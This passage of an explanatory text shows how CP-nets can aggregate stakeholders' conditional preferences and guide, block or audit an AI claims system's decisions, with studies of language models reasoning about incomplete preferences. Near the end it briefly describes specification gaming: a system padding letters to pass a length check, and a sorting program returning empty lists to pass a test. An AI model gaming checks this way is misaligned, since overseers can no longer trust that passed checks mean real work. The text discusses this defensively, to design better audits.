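The designer can work out the result from the preference tables alone, reading one row per person for each attribute. With two-valued attributes and an odd number of people, every round is a simple majority vote. Lang and Xia prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, this procedure finds it. But the procedure also produces a result when there is no Condorcet winner. In the claims example, it chooses Sf even if the accountant prefers Pb to Sf, in which case a majority prefers Pb. The designer should ask the accountant which of the two he prefers before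 calling Sf the group's choice.

Suppose another claimant joins who wants a person to decide if the reasons are full and the system to decide if they are brief. In his CP-net, the arrow runs from Reasons to Decider, so no voting order suits both him and the policyholder. If the group votes on Decider first, he has to guess whether the reasons will be full or brief, and if it votes on Reasons first, she has to guess who will decide. They can still vote in sequence, but either may regret their first vote.

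Sequential voting can then produce a very bad outcome. In one of Lang and Xia's examples, people vote on three issues, assuming that the later ones will be decided as they prefer. They choose an outcome that would lose a majority vote against six of the seven alternatives.

Researchers disagree about how restrictive the shared order is. Lang and Xia argue that it is far weaker than requiring everyone's preferences to be unconditional, and reasonable in cases such as electing a president before a vice-president. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, call it quite restrictive and study votes on complete outcomes instead. If only a few attributes prevent a shared order, a designer can merge them, as in a cyclic network, and let the group vote on the combined values Pf, Pb, Sf and Sb.

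### Voting on pairs of complete outcomes

An mCP-net keeps the networks of all m stakeholders and compares two outcomes by checking each network. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004) propose five rules for combining the results in *mCP nets*. The table applies these rules to the claims example, using only the preferences implied by the three people's preference tables.

| Rule | A beats B if | Unbeaten outcomes | Main weakness |
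|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | nobody prefers B or finds the two incomparable, and someone prefers A | all four | often ranks very little |
| Majority | more people prefer A than prefer B or find them incomparable | Sf | can be intransitive |
| Max | more people prefer A than prefer B, and more prefer A than find them incomparable | Sf | can be intransitive |
| Lex | the most important person who isn't indifferent prefers A | the most important person's favourite | one person may dictate |
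| Rank | A is fewer steps from people's favourites in total | Sb | other outcomes can affect the result |

Majority and Max give the same results here but can differ in larger groups. If three people prefer A, two prefer B and two find them incomparable, A wins under Max but not under Majority.

The example also shows that Majority can be intransitive. Sf beats Sb and Sb beats Pb, but Sf does not beat Pb, because only the garage owner is known to prefer Sf.

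Rank chooses Sb because it measures distance by the fewest worsening flips that lead from a person's favourite to the outcome. Sb is one flip from the policyholder's favourite, Pb, since only the decider changes, while Sf is two flips away. Rank therefore places Sb above Sf for her, although she prefers Sf. The three people's distances add up to 2 for Sb, 3 for Sf, 3 for Pb and 4 for Pf. A designer should be wary of this rule when preferences are conditional, because the shortest chain can make a person's worst outcome look close to their best.

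Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can rank three or more candidates completely and also meet a short list of fairness requirements. Rossi and colleagues compare the rules with their own version of these requirements. The Pareto rule meets all of them, but only because it may leave outcomes unranked. Each of the other four rules can violate one of the requirements.

They also claim that every rule leaves at least one outcome unbeaten, because two outcomes can't beat each other. This argument fails for Majority, because the first of three outcomes can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first. Lukasiewicz and Malizia later proved that even checking whether an unbeaten outcome exists is computationally hard under Majority.

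### Merging the networks into one

An insurer may prefer a single network that it can publish and use without storing everyone's answers. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2023), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, look for the network N that disagrees least with the stakeholders' networks N₁, …, Nₜ on swap questions. They minimise

f(N) = Δ(N, N₁) + … + Δ(N, Nₜ),

where Δ is the number of swap questions that two networks answer differently. Every complete network answers every swap question, so the unranked pairs cause no trouble.

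To find the best network, the designer gives each attribute all the parents that anyone gave it and fills in each row by majority vote. In the claims example, this produces S ≻ P, b ≻ f when a person decides, and f ≻ b when the system decides, each by two votes to one. Three people answering four swap questions each give 12 answers. The merged network differs from four of these, two from the policyholder and one from each of the others.

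The merged network ranks the outcomes

Sf ≻ Sb ≻ Pb ≻ Pf.

The merged network therefore implies that Sf is better than Pb, because it ranks Sf above Sb and Sb above Pb. The policyholder and the garage owner support the first ranking, and the garage owner and the accountant support the second, so only the garage owner supports both. A merged network can thus imply preferences that no majority holds, even if every row has majority support. The designer should check such conclusions with the stakeholders.

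The merged tables can also become very large. Suppose nine people have preferences about the same attribute, and each person's preference depends on a different one of nine other attributes. Their tables have 18 rows in total, but Ali and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the best merged table needs all nine of those attributes as parents and has 512 rows. They show that this growth comes from the number of stakeholders, not the number of attributes. For any fixed number of stakeholders, the best table takes linear time to compute.

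Picking the individual table that disagrees least with the others takes less computation. Its total disagreement is always less than twice the minimum, but can come arbitrarily close to twice. Ali and colleagues improve on this method by taking each person's set of parents in turn, filling in the rows by majority vote, and keeping the best result. Their method never does worse than the simpler one and is sometimes optimal when the simpler one isn't.

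#### Probabilities instead of majorities

A probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, gives the probability of each preference order in each row of a preference table. When the network summarises a group, each probability can be the share of people who hold that preference. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) suggests using PCP-nets when a system interacts with many people who each reveal only a few preferences.

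The claims example gives a PCP-net in which S ≻ P has a probability of two-thirds, as do b ≻ f when a person decides and f ≻ b when the system decides. These figures preserve the size of the minority in each row, but not which preferences belong to the same person. If a program draws each row independently, it gets the wrong distribution of favourites:

| Outcome | Share of people whose favourite it is | Probability of being best in the PCP-net |
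|---|---|---|
| Sf | 33% | 44% |
| Sb | 33% | 22% |
| Pb | 33% | 22% |
| Pf | 0% | 11% |

*Reasoning with PCP-Nets*, by Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues, also studies how to merge people's networks in this way. It gives a fast approximation for dominance queries that was very accurate in the paper's experiments.

Labernia and colleagues' online algorithm instead learns one average network directly from many users' comparisons, but it would treat the policyholder's consistent preference for a person as noise.

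### How much computation the methods need

Sequential voting is cheap. For 100 stakeholders and ten attributes, a program reads 1,000 rows. Voting on complete outcomes is harder because the program needs dominance queries. Lukasiewicz and Malizia worked out the difficulty for acyclic networks of two-valued attributes in which the necessary chains are not too long:

| Question | Pareto | Majority |
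|---|---|---|
| Does A beat B? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is A unbeaten? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is any outcome unbeaten? | always yes | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does A beat every other outcome? | easy | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Researchers believe the last two problems under Majority are harder than any in NP. Pareto is easier because a single stakeholder who doesn't prefer A to B is enough to show that A doesn't beat B.

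With ten attributes and 100 stakeholders, a program can check every pair of outcomes for each person, about 52 million checks in total. With 30 attributes, there are too many pairs to check, so an insurer would need sequential voting or a merged network.

### Studies of stakeholders judging machine learning models

The methods above come with proofs and small examples. Researchers have also asked larger groups which machine learning models they prefer, but without using CP-nets.

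In a 2022 online survey, researchers randomly assigned 739 people to four stakeholder roles and asked each person to rank five models that differed in accuracy and fairness. Each group's priorities matched its role. Information about the other three stakeholders did not change people's priorities, so a designer can't rely on it to produce agreement. But the participants were playing roles, and people with a real stake might respond differently.

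Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, let the groups emerge from the answers. They showed 837 Americans the records of ten job applicants, together with the predictions of two imaginary models about who would be hired. The models differed on two applicants. Each participant chose the better model 20 times, with new predictions each time. The researchers then fitted an additive score to each person's choices, with a weight for each of seven metrics, and sorted the people into five clusters:

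| Cluster | People | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | favoured specificity over precision, with no clear view on fairness |
| B | 368 | favoured precision over specificity, with no clear view on fairness |
| C | 41 | wanted skilled applicants recommended, and equal detection of successful Black and white applicants |
| D | 29 | gave low weight to both of cluster C's concerns |
| E | 22 | wanted similar recommendation rates for Black and white applicants |

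Specificity is the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model predicted would not be hired. Precision is the share of predicted hires who were hired. The table follows the paper's results section because the paper's later discussion swaps the descriptions of clusters A and B.

Clusters A and B contain 89 percent of the participants, so Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's preferences could marginalise the people who care about fairness. They recommend recruiting diverse evaluators and checking which attributes are common among those who disagree with the majority. Their sample was unusual because 95 percent of the participants had developed machine learning models.

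The near-even split between A and B may be partly noise. Recommending someone who was not hired lowers both a model's precision and its specificity, so 20 choices are not many for estimating the two weights separately. Random answers could produce a high weight on either measure and a low weight on the other.

An additive score also can't show whether a person's priorities depend on the situation. Yokota and Nakao cite earlier research in which people gave accuracy more weight relative to fairness when a model predicted cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. A designer could have asked the job-matching participants to choose between the same two models twice, first assuming that a recruiter reads every application and then assuming that the system rejects applicants automatically. Someone who wanted more recommendations in one case and fewer in the other would look indifferent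 if their answers were averaged. Since people usually want more of both accuracy and fairness, such questions would mostly reveal changes in the relative importance of the two, which a TCP-net can record and a plain CP-net can't.

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, go a step further and combine the stakeholders' preferences into decisions. Their framework gives each stakeholder a reward between 0 and 1 for every action and result in a given context. A compromise function then turns the expected rewards into one choice. Suppose two ways of handling a claim give three stakeholders these rewards:

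| Option | Rewards | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Y | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Maximising the sum of the rewards leads to X. Maximising the lowest reward leads to Y, and so does maximising the product, a simple form of Nash bargaining. The choice of what to maximise therefore determines how much protection a minority gets.

The researchers tested the framework on loan applications, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders, and on home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent. Strategies that served a single interest did well on measures such as accuracy but worse on fairness. More accurate predictions didn't clearly change the relative performance of the compromise functions.

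However, the stakeholders were simulated. The researchers wrote the rewards and added random noise, so the tests show how the functions behave, not what banks or parents want. The rewards can depend on the context and the action together, so they can represent conditional preferences, but someone would have to elicit those preferences. Swap questions could establish where a real applicant's preferences reverse, but they wouldn't provide the numerical rewards. The functions also require one person's reward of 0.6 to be comparable with another's.

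### Whether to aggregate at all

Aggregation can hide the preferences of people who are outvoted. In the claims example, the merged network records only S ≻ P, although one person in three disagrees. Aggregation also gives every vote equal weight, because CP-nets don't record how strong a preference is, so two people who barely care who decides can outvote a policyholder who cares a great deal.

People may also answer strategically. Suppose the accountant cares more about short letters than about who decides, and knows how the others will vote. If he votes honestly in the sequential vote, the result is Sf. If he instead votes for a person in the first round, against his own preference, a person wins by two to one. Brief reasons then also win by two to one, because the policyholder wants them from a person. The result is Pb, which the accountant prefers to Sf.

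Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that changing the order of the attributes can't completely prevent bad results when people vote strategically. Changing the voting rule can't fully remove the incentive to do so either. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule can select any of three or more outcomes and no one person dictates the result, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking. Vineis and colleagues derive a limit on how much a group of dishonest stakeholders can lower a decision's overall score. They leave some of the constants unspecified, so an insurer would have to work these out before calculating the limit for its own system.

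The insurer still has to decide how many claims handlers to hire and how to program the system. If it refuses to combine people's preferences, its managers will choose the policy themselves, and nobody will be able to check whose preferences they followed. A stated rule for combining preferences can be unfair to a minority, but the minority can see how it lost and argue for a different rule.

The insurer can also reduce the number of preferences it has to combine. Rossi and colleagues describe friends who must share a main course but can each have cheese or dessert. Letters are like the last course, because one claimant can get full reasons while another gets brief ones. If each claimant chooses their own letter, the policyholder and the garage owner get full reasons from the system and the accountant gets brief ones. The insurer then has to combine only the preferences about Decider. If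 there are enough claims handlers, it could make the system the default and let anyone who objects ask for a person.

For attributes that everyone must share, the designer should keep the individual networks and publish the vote on each row by type of stakeholder. Two rows can both pass by two to one but need different responses if claimants oppose one while the insurer's staff support it, and claimants are divided on the other.

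## Using the network to guide or check an AI system's decisions

An insurer can use an elicited network to choose the system's decisions, to block bad ones, or to measure how far the system's behaviour differs from what stakeholders want. The insurer can use a claimant's own network or one that combines several people's preferences, although a combined network can imply preferences that no majority holds.

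### Choosing, blocking and monitoring decisions

To choose a decision, a program lists the possible outcomes for a claim and keeps those that no other outcome on the list dominates. If no claims handler is free, the policyholder's network leaves only Sqf, a same-day decision by the system with full reasons.

The network can also check decisions that come from elsewhere, such as a language model. The program compares the proposed outcome with each possible alternative and blocks it if any of them dominates it:

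| Proposed | Also possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swf | Sqf | Block, because she prefers the same day when the system decides |
| Pqf | Pwf, Sqf | Block, because she prefers a week when a person decides |
| Pqb | Pwf | Allow, because the two are incomparable |
| Sqf | Swf, Sqb, Swb | Allow, because Sqf dominates the other three |

The chain of flips behind each block shows which rows the proposal goes against, so the insurer can explain the block. Because long chains are less reliable, the insurer might block a proposal automatically only if a single flip would improve it, and send the other cases to an employee.

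To monitor the system, the insurer can report the share of decisions in which the system chose an outcome that an available alternative dominated. This share depends on which alternatives were available. If the insurer dismisses all its claims handlers, Sqf becomes the best outcome available to the policyholder, and the share is zero if the system always chooses it, although she ranks four outcomes above it. The insurer should therefore also report how often claimants get the outcome they like best of all, whether or not it was available.

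### Two networks and two thresholds

A claimant's preferences shouldn't always settle how a system handles a claim, because the decision may affect other people or breach a principle. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), by Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable, proposes a second CP-net for ethical priorities. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, summarise the procedure:

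1. Build one CP-net for the user's preferences and another for the ethical priorities, over the same attributes.
2. Measure the distance between the orders that the two networks imply.
3. If the distance is below a first threshold, follow the user's preferences.
4. If it is not, go down the user's order until a decision is close enough to the ethical priorities. A second threshold defines "close enough".

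Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, define the distance by going through every pair of outcomes and adding up penalties. The penalty for a pair is

- 0 if both networks rank it the same way, or neither ranks it;
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways;
- p if only one of them ranks it, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

Suppose the ethical priorities for the claims system are that a person should decide and that claimants should get full reasons, each regardless of the other. Leaving out Time, this network puts Pf first and Sb last, and doesn't rank Pb against Sf. The policyholder's order is Pb ≻ Pf ≻ Sf ≻ Sb. The table compares the two networks:

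| Pair | Policyholder prefers | Ethical priorities favour | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pb and Pf | Pb | Pf | 1 |
| Pb and Sf | Pb | neither | p |
| Pb and Sb | Pb | Pb | 0 |
| Pf and Sf | Pf | Pf | 0 |
| Pf and Sb | Pf | Pf | 0 |
| Sf and Sb | Sf | Sf | 0 |

With p = 0.5, the penalties add up to 1.5. Loreggia and colleagues divide the total by the number of outcomes to get a distance between 0 and 1. The result can exceed 1, so it is better to divide by the number of pairs, which gives the policyholder a distance of 1.5/6 = 0.25.

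The same calculation gives 0.5 for the garage owner, who wants the system and full reasons, and 0.83 for the accountant, who wants the system and brief reasons. Suppose the first threshold is 0.3, and the second allows decisions at most one worsening flip away from Pf, the best outcome by the ethical priorities. (Rossi and Mattei's summary doesn't specify how to measure the distance for a single decision, and counting flips is one simple way.)

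| Person | Distance | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | 0.25 | Passes the first threshold | Pb |
| Garage owner | 0.5 | Fails the first, but his favourite is one flip from Pf | Sf |
| Accountant | 0.83 | Fails the first, and his favourite is two flips from Pf | Sf or Pb |

The accountant's network doesn't rank Sf against Pb, so the procedure needs another rule to choose between them.

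The choice of p can also change the result. With p = 0.9, the policyholder's distance rises to 0.32 and she fails the first threshold. There is no obvious way to decide how bad it is when one network ranks a pair and the other doesn't.

A more serious problem is that the distance counts a pair as agreement when neither network ranks it. The accountant's preferences are the opposite of the ethical priorities, yet his distance from them is less than 1. With more attributes, the distance between opposite networks falls further below 1. Suppose a user's network and an ethical network have the same ten two-valued attributes and no arrows, and the user always prefers the value that the ethical network ranks lower. Each network ranks only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs. The networks disagree on all of these, but the distance is only 0.11, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would follow a user who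 rejects every ethical priority.

A designer can avoid this by dividing the penalties by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks, or by counting the swap questions on which the two networks differ, as Ali and colleagues do when they merge networks. For the policyholder, the garage owner and the accountant, the shares are 25, 50 and 100 percent.

Both thresholds are value judgements. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports experiments in which conforming to the ethical principles didn't significantly reduce the quality of decisions, measured by the user's own standard. How much a particular person loses still depends on their network, which is why the accountant loses his favourite here and the garage owner loses nothing.

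Francesca Rossi outlines a stricter alternative in a set of slides, which doesn't require anyone to set a threshold. The designer merges the two networks and gives priority to the ethical one, so the user's preferences count only where they are consistent with it. Everyone then gets Pf if it is possible. If handlers have no time to write full reasons, the ethical priorities don't rank the two best remaining outcomes against each other. The user's preferences then decide, so the policyholder gets Pb and the garage owner gets Sf.

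A designer can use the same distance to audit a system. The designer gives the system swap questions as test cases, builds a CP-net from its choices, and compares that network with the stakeholders' network. The rows that differ show where the system departs from the stakeholders' preferences.

### Estimating the distance in larger networks

Calculating the exact distance between two CP-nets requires comparing every pair of outcomes in both, which takes too long when there are many attributes. Loreggia and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, CPMETRIC, to estimate the distance from the CP-nets' graphs and preference tables alone.

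They generated up to 1,000 random CP-nets for each number of two-valued attributes from three to seven. They trained the model on pairs drawn from 90 percent of these networks, tested it on pairs from the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits. The table compares one version of CPMETRIC with the best earlier approximation. The times are for deciding which of two networks is closer to a third.

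| Attributes | Average error, earlier method | Average error, CPMETRIC | Time, earlier method | Time, CPMETRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.69 ms | 0.09 ms |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 1.09 ms | 0.10 ms |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 1.85 ms | 0.10 ms |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 3.16 ms | 0.11 ms |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 4.65 ms | 0.14 ms |

In a second test, a version of the model had to place each distance in one of ten equal intervals. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was between 0.65 and 0.75, compared with about 0.19 for random guessing. The paper claims more than 70 percent for networks of every size, but no version of the model reached that for networks with seven attributes.

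An error of 0.026 can change the result for a user close to the threshold but otherwise matters little. The model also had few pairs of very similar or very different networks to train on, because the distances between random networks cluster around the middle. A designer who wants to follow only users close to the ethical priorities would set a low threshold, where there was less training data.

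For a network built from interviews, CPMETRIC's approximation is seldom necessary, because a computer can check every pair exactly even with ten two-valued attributes. CPMETRIC would be useful for comparing thousands of users or for much larger networks, but Loreggia and colleagues didn't test it on those.

### When people think a rule may be broken

A network of ethical priorities needs to allow for exceptions, because people don't apply even simple rules rigidly. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied this in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* by asking when someone may jump a queue. They wrote 25 scenarios, with 12 set at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. The person who wants to skip the queue might be a customer who dropped his soup spoon and wants another, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar, or a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

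The researchers recruited 407 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person saw the scenarios for one location and judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the person who jumped, several people in the queue and the queue as a whole, and how things would go if everyone in the same situation did it. Half the participants made these estimates before judging and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

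The share of people who approved varied gradually from one scenario to the next, and no simple rule explained their judgements. If they had followed the rule that only those who don't want the main service may go first, they would have accepted some scenarios unanimously and rejected the others. Approval fell as the estimated harm rose, and it was most closely related to answers to the question about everyone doing the same. The benefit to the person who jumped the queue had no detectable effect.

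Judgements at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers conclude that location can affect the judgement directly. However, the reasons for jumping the queue were mostly different at each location, so they may explain some of the difference.

Awad and colleagues found that an ordinary CP-net couldn't represent this process, because all its variables are things people have preferences about. They extended it to a SEP-net, which has three kinds of variable:

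| Kind of variable | Where its value comes from | Possible example for claims |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The circumstances | The size of the claim |
| Evaluation | An estimate of the consequences | How long other claimants will have to wait |
| Preference | The choice itself | Decider, Time and Reasons |

A preference can depend directly on the scenario, as when someone refuses to let anybody jump a queue at an airport. The researchers compare this to fast, rule-based thinking. A preference can also depend on the evaluations, which represent slower thinking about consequences. A program finds the best decision by taking the scenario as given, filling in the evaluations and then reading the preference tables. A SEP-net never compares outcomes from different scenarios to rank them.

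SEP-nets can become large. Six of the evaluations affected people's judgements, which the researchers tested by dividing each evaluation into four bands. A full preference table with those bands would have 4,096 rows, not counting any added for location. No one could fill that in through swap questions, so a designer would have to fit a model to people's answers instead. According to a 2025 summary of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, the researchers' model predicted judgements better than standard machine learning methods.

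### When the network doesn't rank the options

Suppose a claims handler can either take a week and write full reasons or reply the same day with brief ones. The policyholder's network leaves these outcomes, Pwf and Pqb, incomparable, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system should do in such cases.

The AI system could ask her. This makes sense if she is easy to reach and the choice will come up again, because her answer can be added to the network as a statement about which attribute matters more. It could pass the choice to an employee, which suits rare cases with serious consequences. Or it could apply a tie-break, such as choosing the faster option, which is reasonable if little depends on the choice and claimants can find out the rule.

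If the designer chooses none of these, the software may take the first option on the list, and nobody will know that this has become the insurer's policy.

The system doesn't need to ask about every gap in the network. If Pwb is also possible, it is better than both Pwf and Pqb, so the order of those two doesn't matter. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general rule. A system should act if some action is acceptable however the missing preferences turn out. It should ask if there is an acceptable action for each way they could turn out, but no single action is acceptable in every case. If no action satisfies the constraints, more information about preferences won't help, and the system should propose the permitted change to the constraints with the lowest penalty.

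### How language models handle missing preferences

A language model that acts for a claimant will often be given preferences that don't determine a decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect this. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B lists of preferences and asked questions about them. Only some of the questions had a definite answer.

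One task was to compare two bundles of items using a person's ranking of the single items. If someone ranks A first, B second, C third and D fourth, the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer A and D together to B and C together. In such cases, the models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item. On complete rankings of 50 items without ties, GPT-5.2 identified 17 percent of these cases as undetermined, and the other three models identified none. All four chose the bundle with the best item even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Their answers seldom mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption. When the ranking did determine which bundle was preferred, the models were always right, except for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 85 percent on incomplete rankings.

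In another task, which closely resembles a dominance query, the models read a list of pairwise preferences and had to work out whether a chain of them connected two items. Claude and Gemini often ranked items that no chain connected, for example by assuming the list contained a typo. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually recognised unconnected pairs but also missed chains that existed.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer made all four models nearly perfect on the unranked pairs. But it led Claude to choose that answer even when a chain existed, and its accuracy on nine-step chains fell from 100 to 33 percent. Letting the models write and run code didn't solve the problem with bundles, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

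Li and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. For each task, the models had to choose between acting, asking about a preference, asking about the group's objective and changing a constraint. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but only one task in each pair required asking a question or changing a constraint. The table shows percentages for 2,160 tasks, first with the original instructions and then with instructions that specified what a complete answer must contain.

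| Model | Instructions | Right decision | Right on both tasks in a pair | Complete answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 93 | 86 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Explicit | 95 | 89 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Original | 86 | 74 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Explicit | 91 | 82 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 92 | 84 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Explicit | 96 | 92 | 96 |

The low figures for complete answers under the original instructions are partly due to the test itself. In a larger set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised all 720 cases that required a change of constraint, but the checking program rejected every answer because the resulting action was missing from the expected field, which the original instructions hadn't always specified.

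In the same set, 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 wrong decisions were on tasks where the model should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. The models in the August study tended to make the opposite mistake, answering when they should have said that they couldn't. The tasks and models differ, but one likely reason for the contrast is that Li and colleagues offered asking as an option, while most of Hosseini and colleagues' questions gave no hint that an answer might be impossible.

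Neither study used CP-nets, but the results suggest that an insurer shouldn't leave the comparison to a language model. An ordinary program can run the dominance query and report that one outcome is better or that the pair is unranked, and the language model can then explain the result to the claimant. If the insurer does use a language model for the comparison, it should test ranked and unranked pairs separately, because a model that always responds with a question would do well on unranked pairs and badly on ranked ones.

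### Objections

Rossi and Mattei call proposals like the two-threshold one initial attempts, and they report no deployed AI system that uses CP-nets in this way. Loreggia and colleagues and Awad and colleagues don't report one either. They mention only that CP-nets have been used to compose web services and in decision aids. The objections below are therefore about designs that, as far as these papers show, nobody has tried in practice.

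**Preferences may be a poor guide to what is right.** Most claimants might prefer a rule that treats an unpopular group badly, and a network that accurately recorded that preference would still be a bad basis for decisions. Awad and colleagues describe their study as a contribution to descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think is right, rather than normative ethics, which concerns what is right.

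A defender of the method can reply that people have moral preferences as well as selfish ones. Awad and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's view that moral judgements are a form of preference driven by moral reasoning. Asking about the two kinds separately, as the two-network proposal does, at least keeps a claimant's convenience from being mistaken for a principle. But Rossi and Mattei ask who should supply the ethical network, given that principles differ between cultures and change over time. They leave the question open, though they want the affected communities to have a voice alongside experts from several disciplines. An insurer should therefore publish who wrote the ethical priorities, review them regularly, and treat legal duties as binding whatever the stakeholders prefer.

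**Ethical priorities may not fit "all else equal" statements.** A CP-net can record that one decision is worse than another, but not that a decision is forbidden. If every possible outcome breaches a duty, the program will still pick one. Parent attributes also take priority over the attributes that depend on them, so a duty about Reasons may count for less than one about Decider just because of how the designer drew the arrows.

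CP-nets suit contrary-to-duty norms, which are awkward for simpler rules. Such a norm applies when someone has already broken another norm, as in "A person should decide, but if the system decides anyway, it must give full reasons." The policyholder's tables have this form. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the example of a community whose preference about fences depends on whether there is a dog, and which has a further preference that depends on whether there is a fence.

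Absolute duties are better kept outside the network. The program can remove every forbidden outcome first, use the CP-net to choose from the rest, and call an employee if nothing remains. Where people can recognise a breach but can't state the rule, examples may work better than tables. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples which films the children may watch. The designer then sets how much weight to give these limits relative to the children's own tastes.

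**The attributes may be impossible to measure in the system's output.** *Ethics2vec* argues that most human ethical considerations involve values that people can't measure or compare, such as the value of a patient's life and the cost of treatment. It argues that aligning a system with these values therefore requires a common space in which distances can be measured. A CP-net avoids part of this difficulty because it needs only a preference order over each attribute's values and can leave hard comparisons unresolved. But a program still has to determine the value of each attribute in a real decision.

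In the claims example, Time is easy to read from a log. Decider is harder, because the log may name a person who approved the system's recommendation within seconds. Reasons is harder still, because a long letter may still give no explanation. If the program judges letters by their length, a system trained to pass the check may learn to pad them. Rossi and Mattei give the example of a sorting program that always returned an empty list because the test counted an empty list as sorted.

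Before the insurer relies on automatic checks, two employees should independently label a sample of decisions. If they often disagree about whether a letter gives full reasons, the attribute needs a clearer definition. If they agree with each other but not with the program, the program is measuring the wrong thing. The employees should repeat this after every change to the system, because a new version may pass the checks in a different way.
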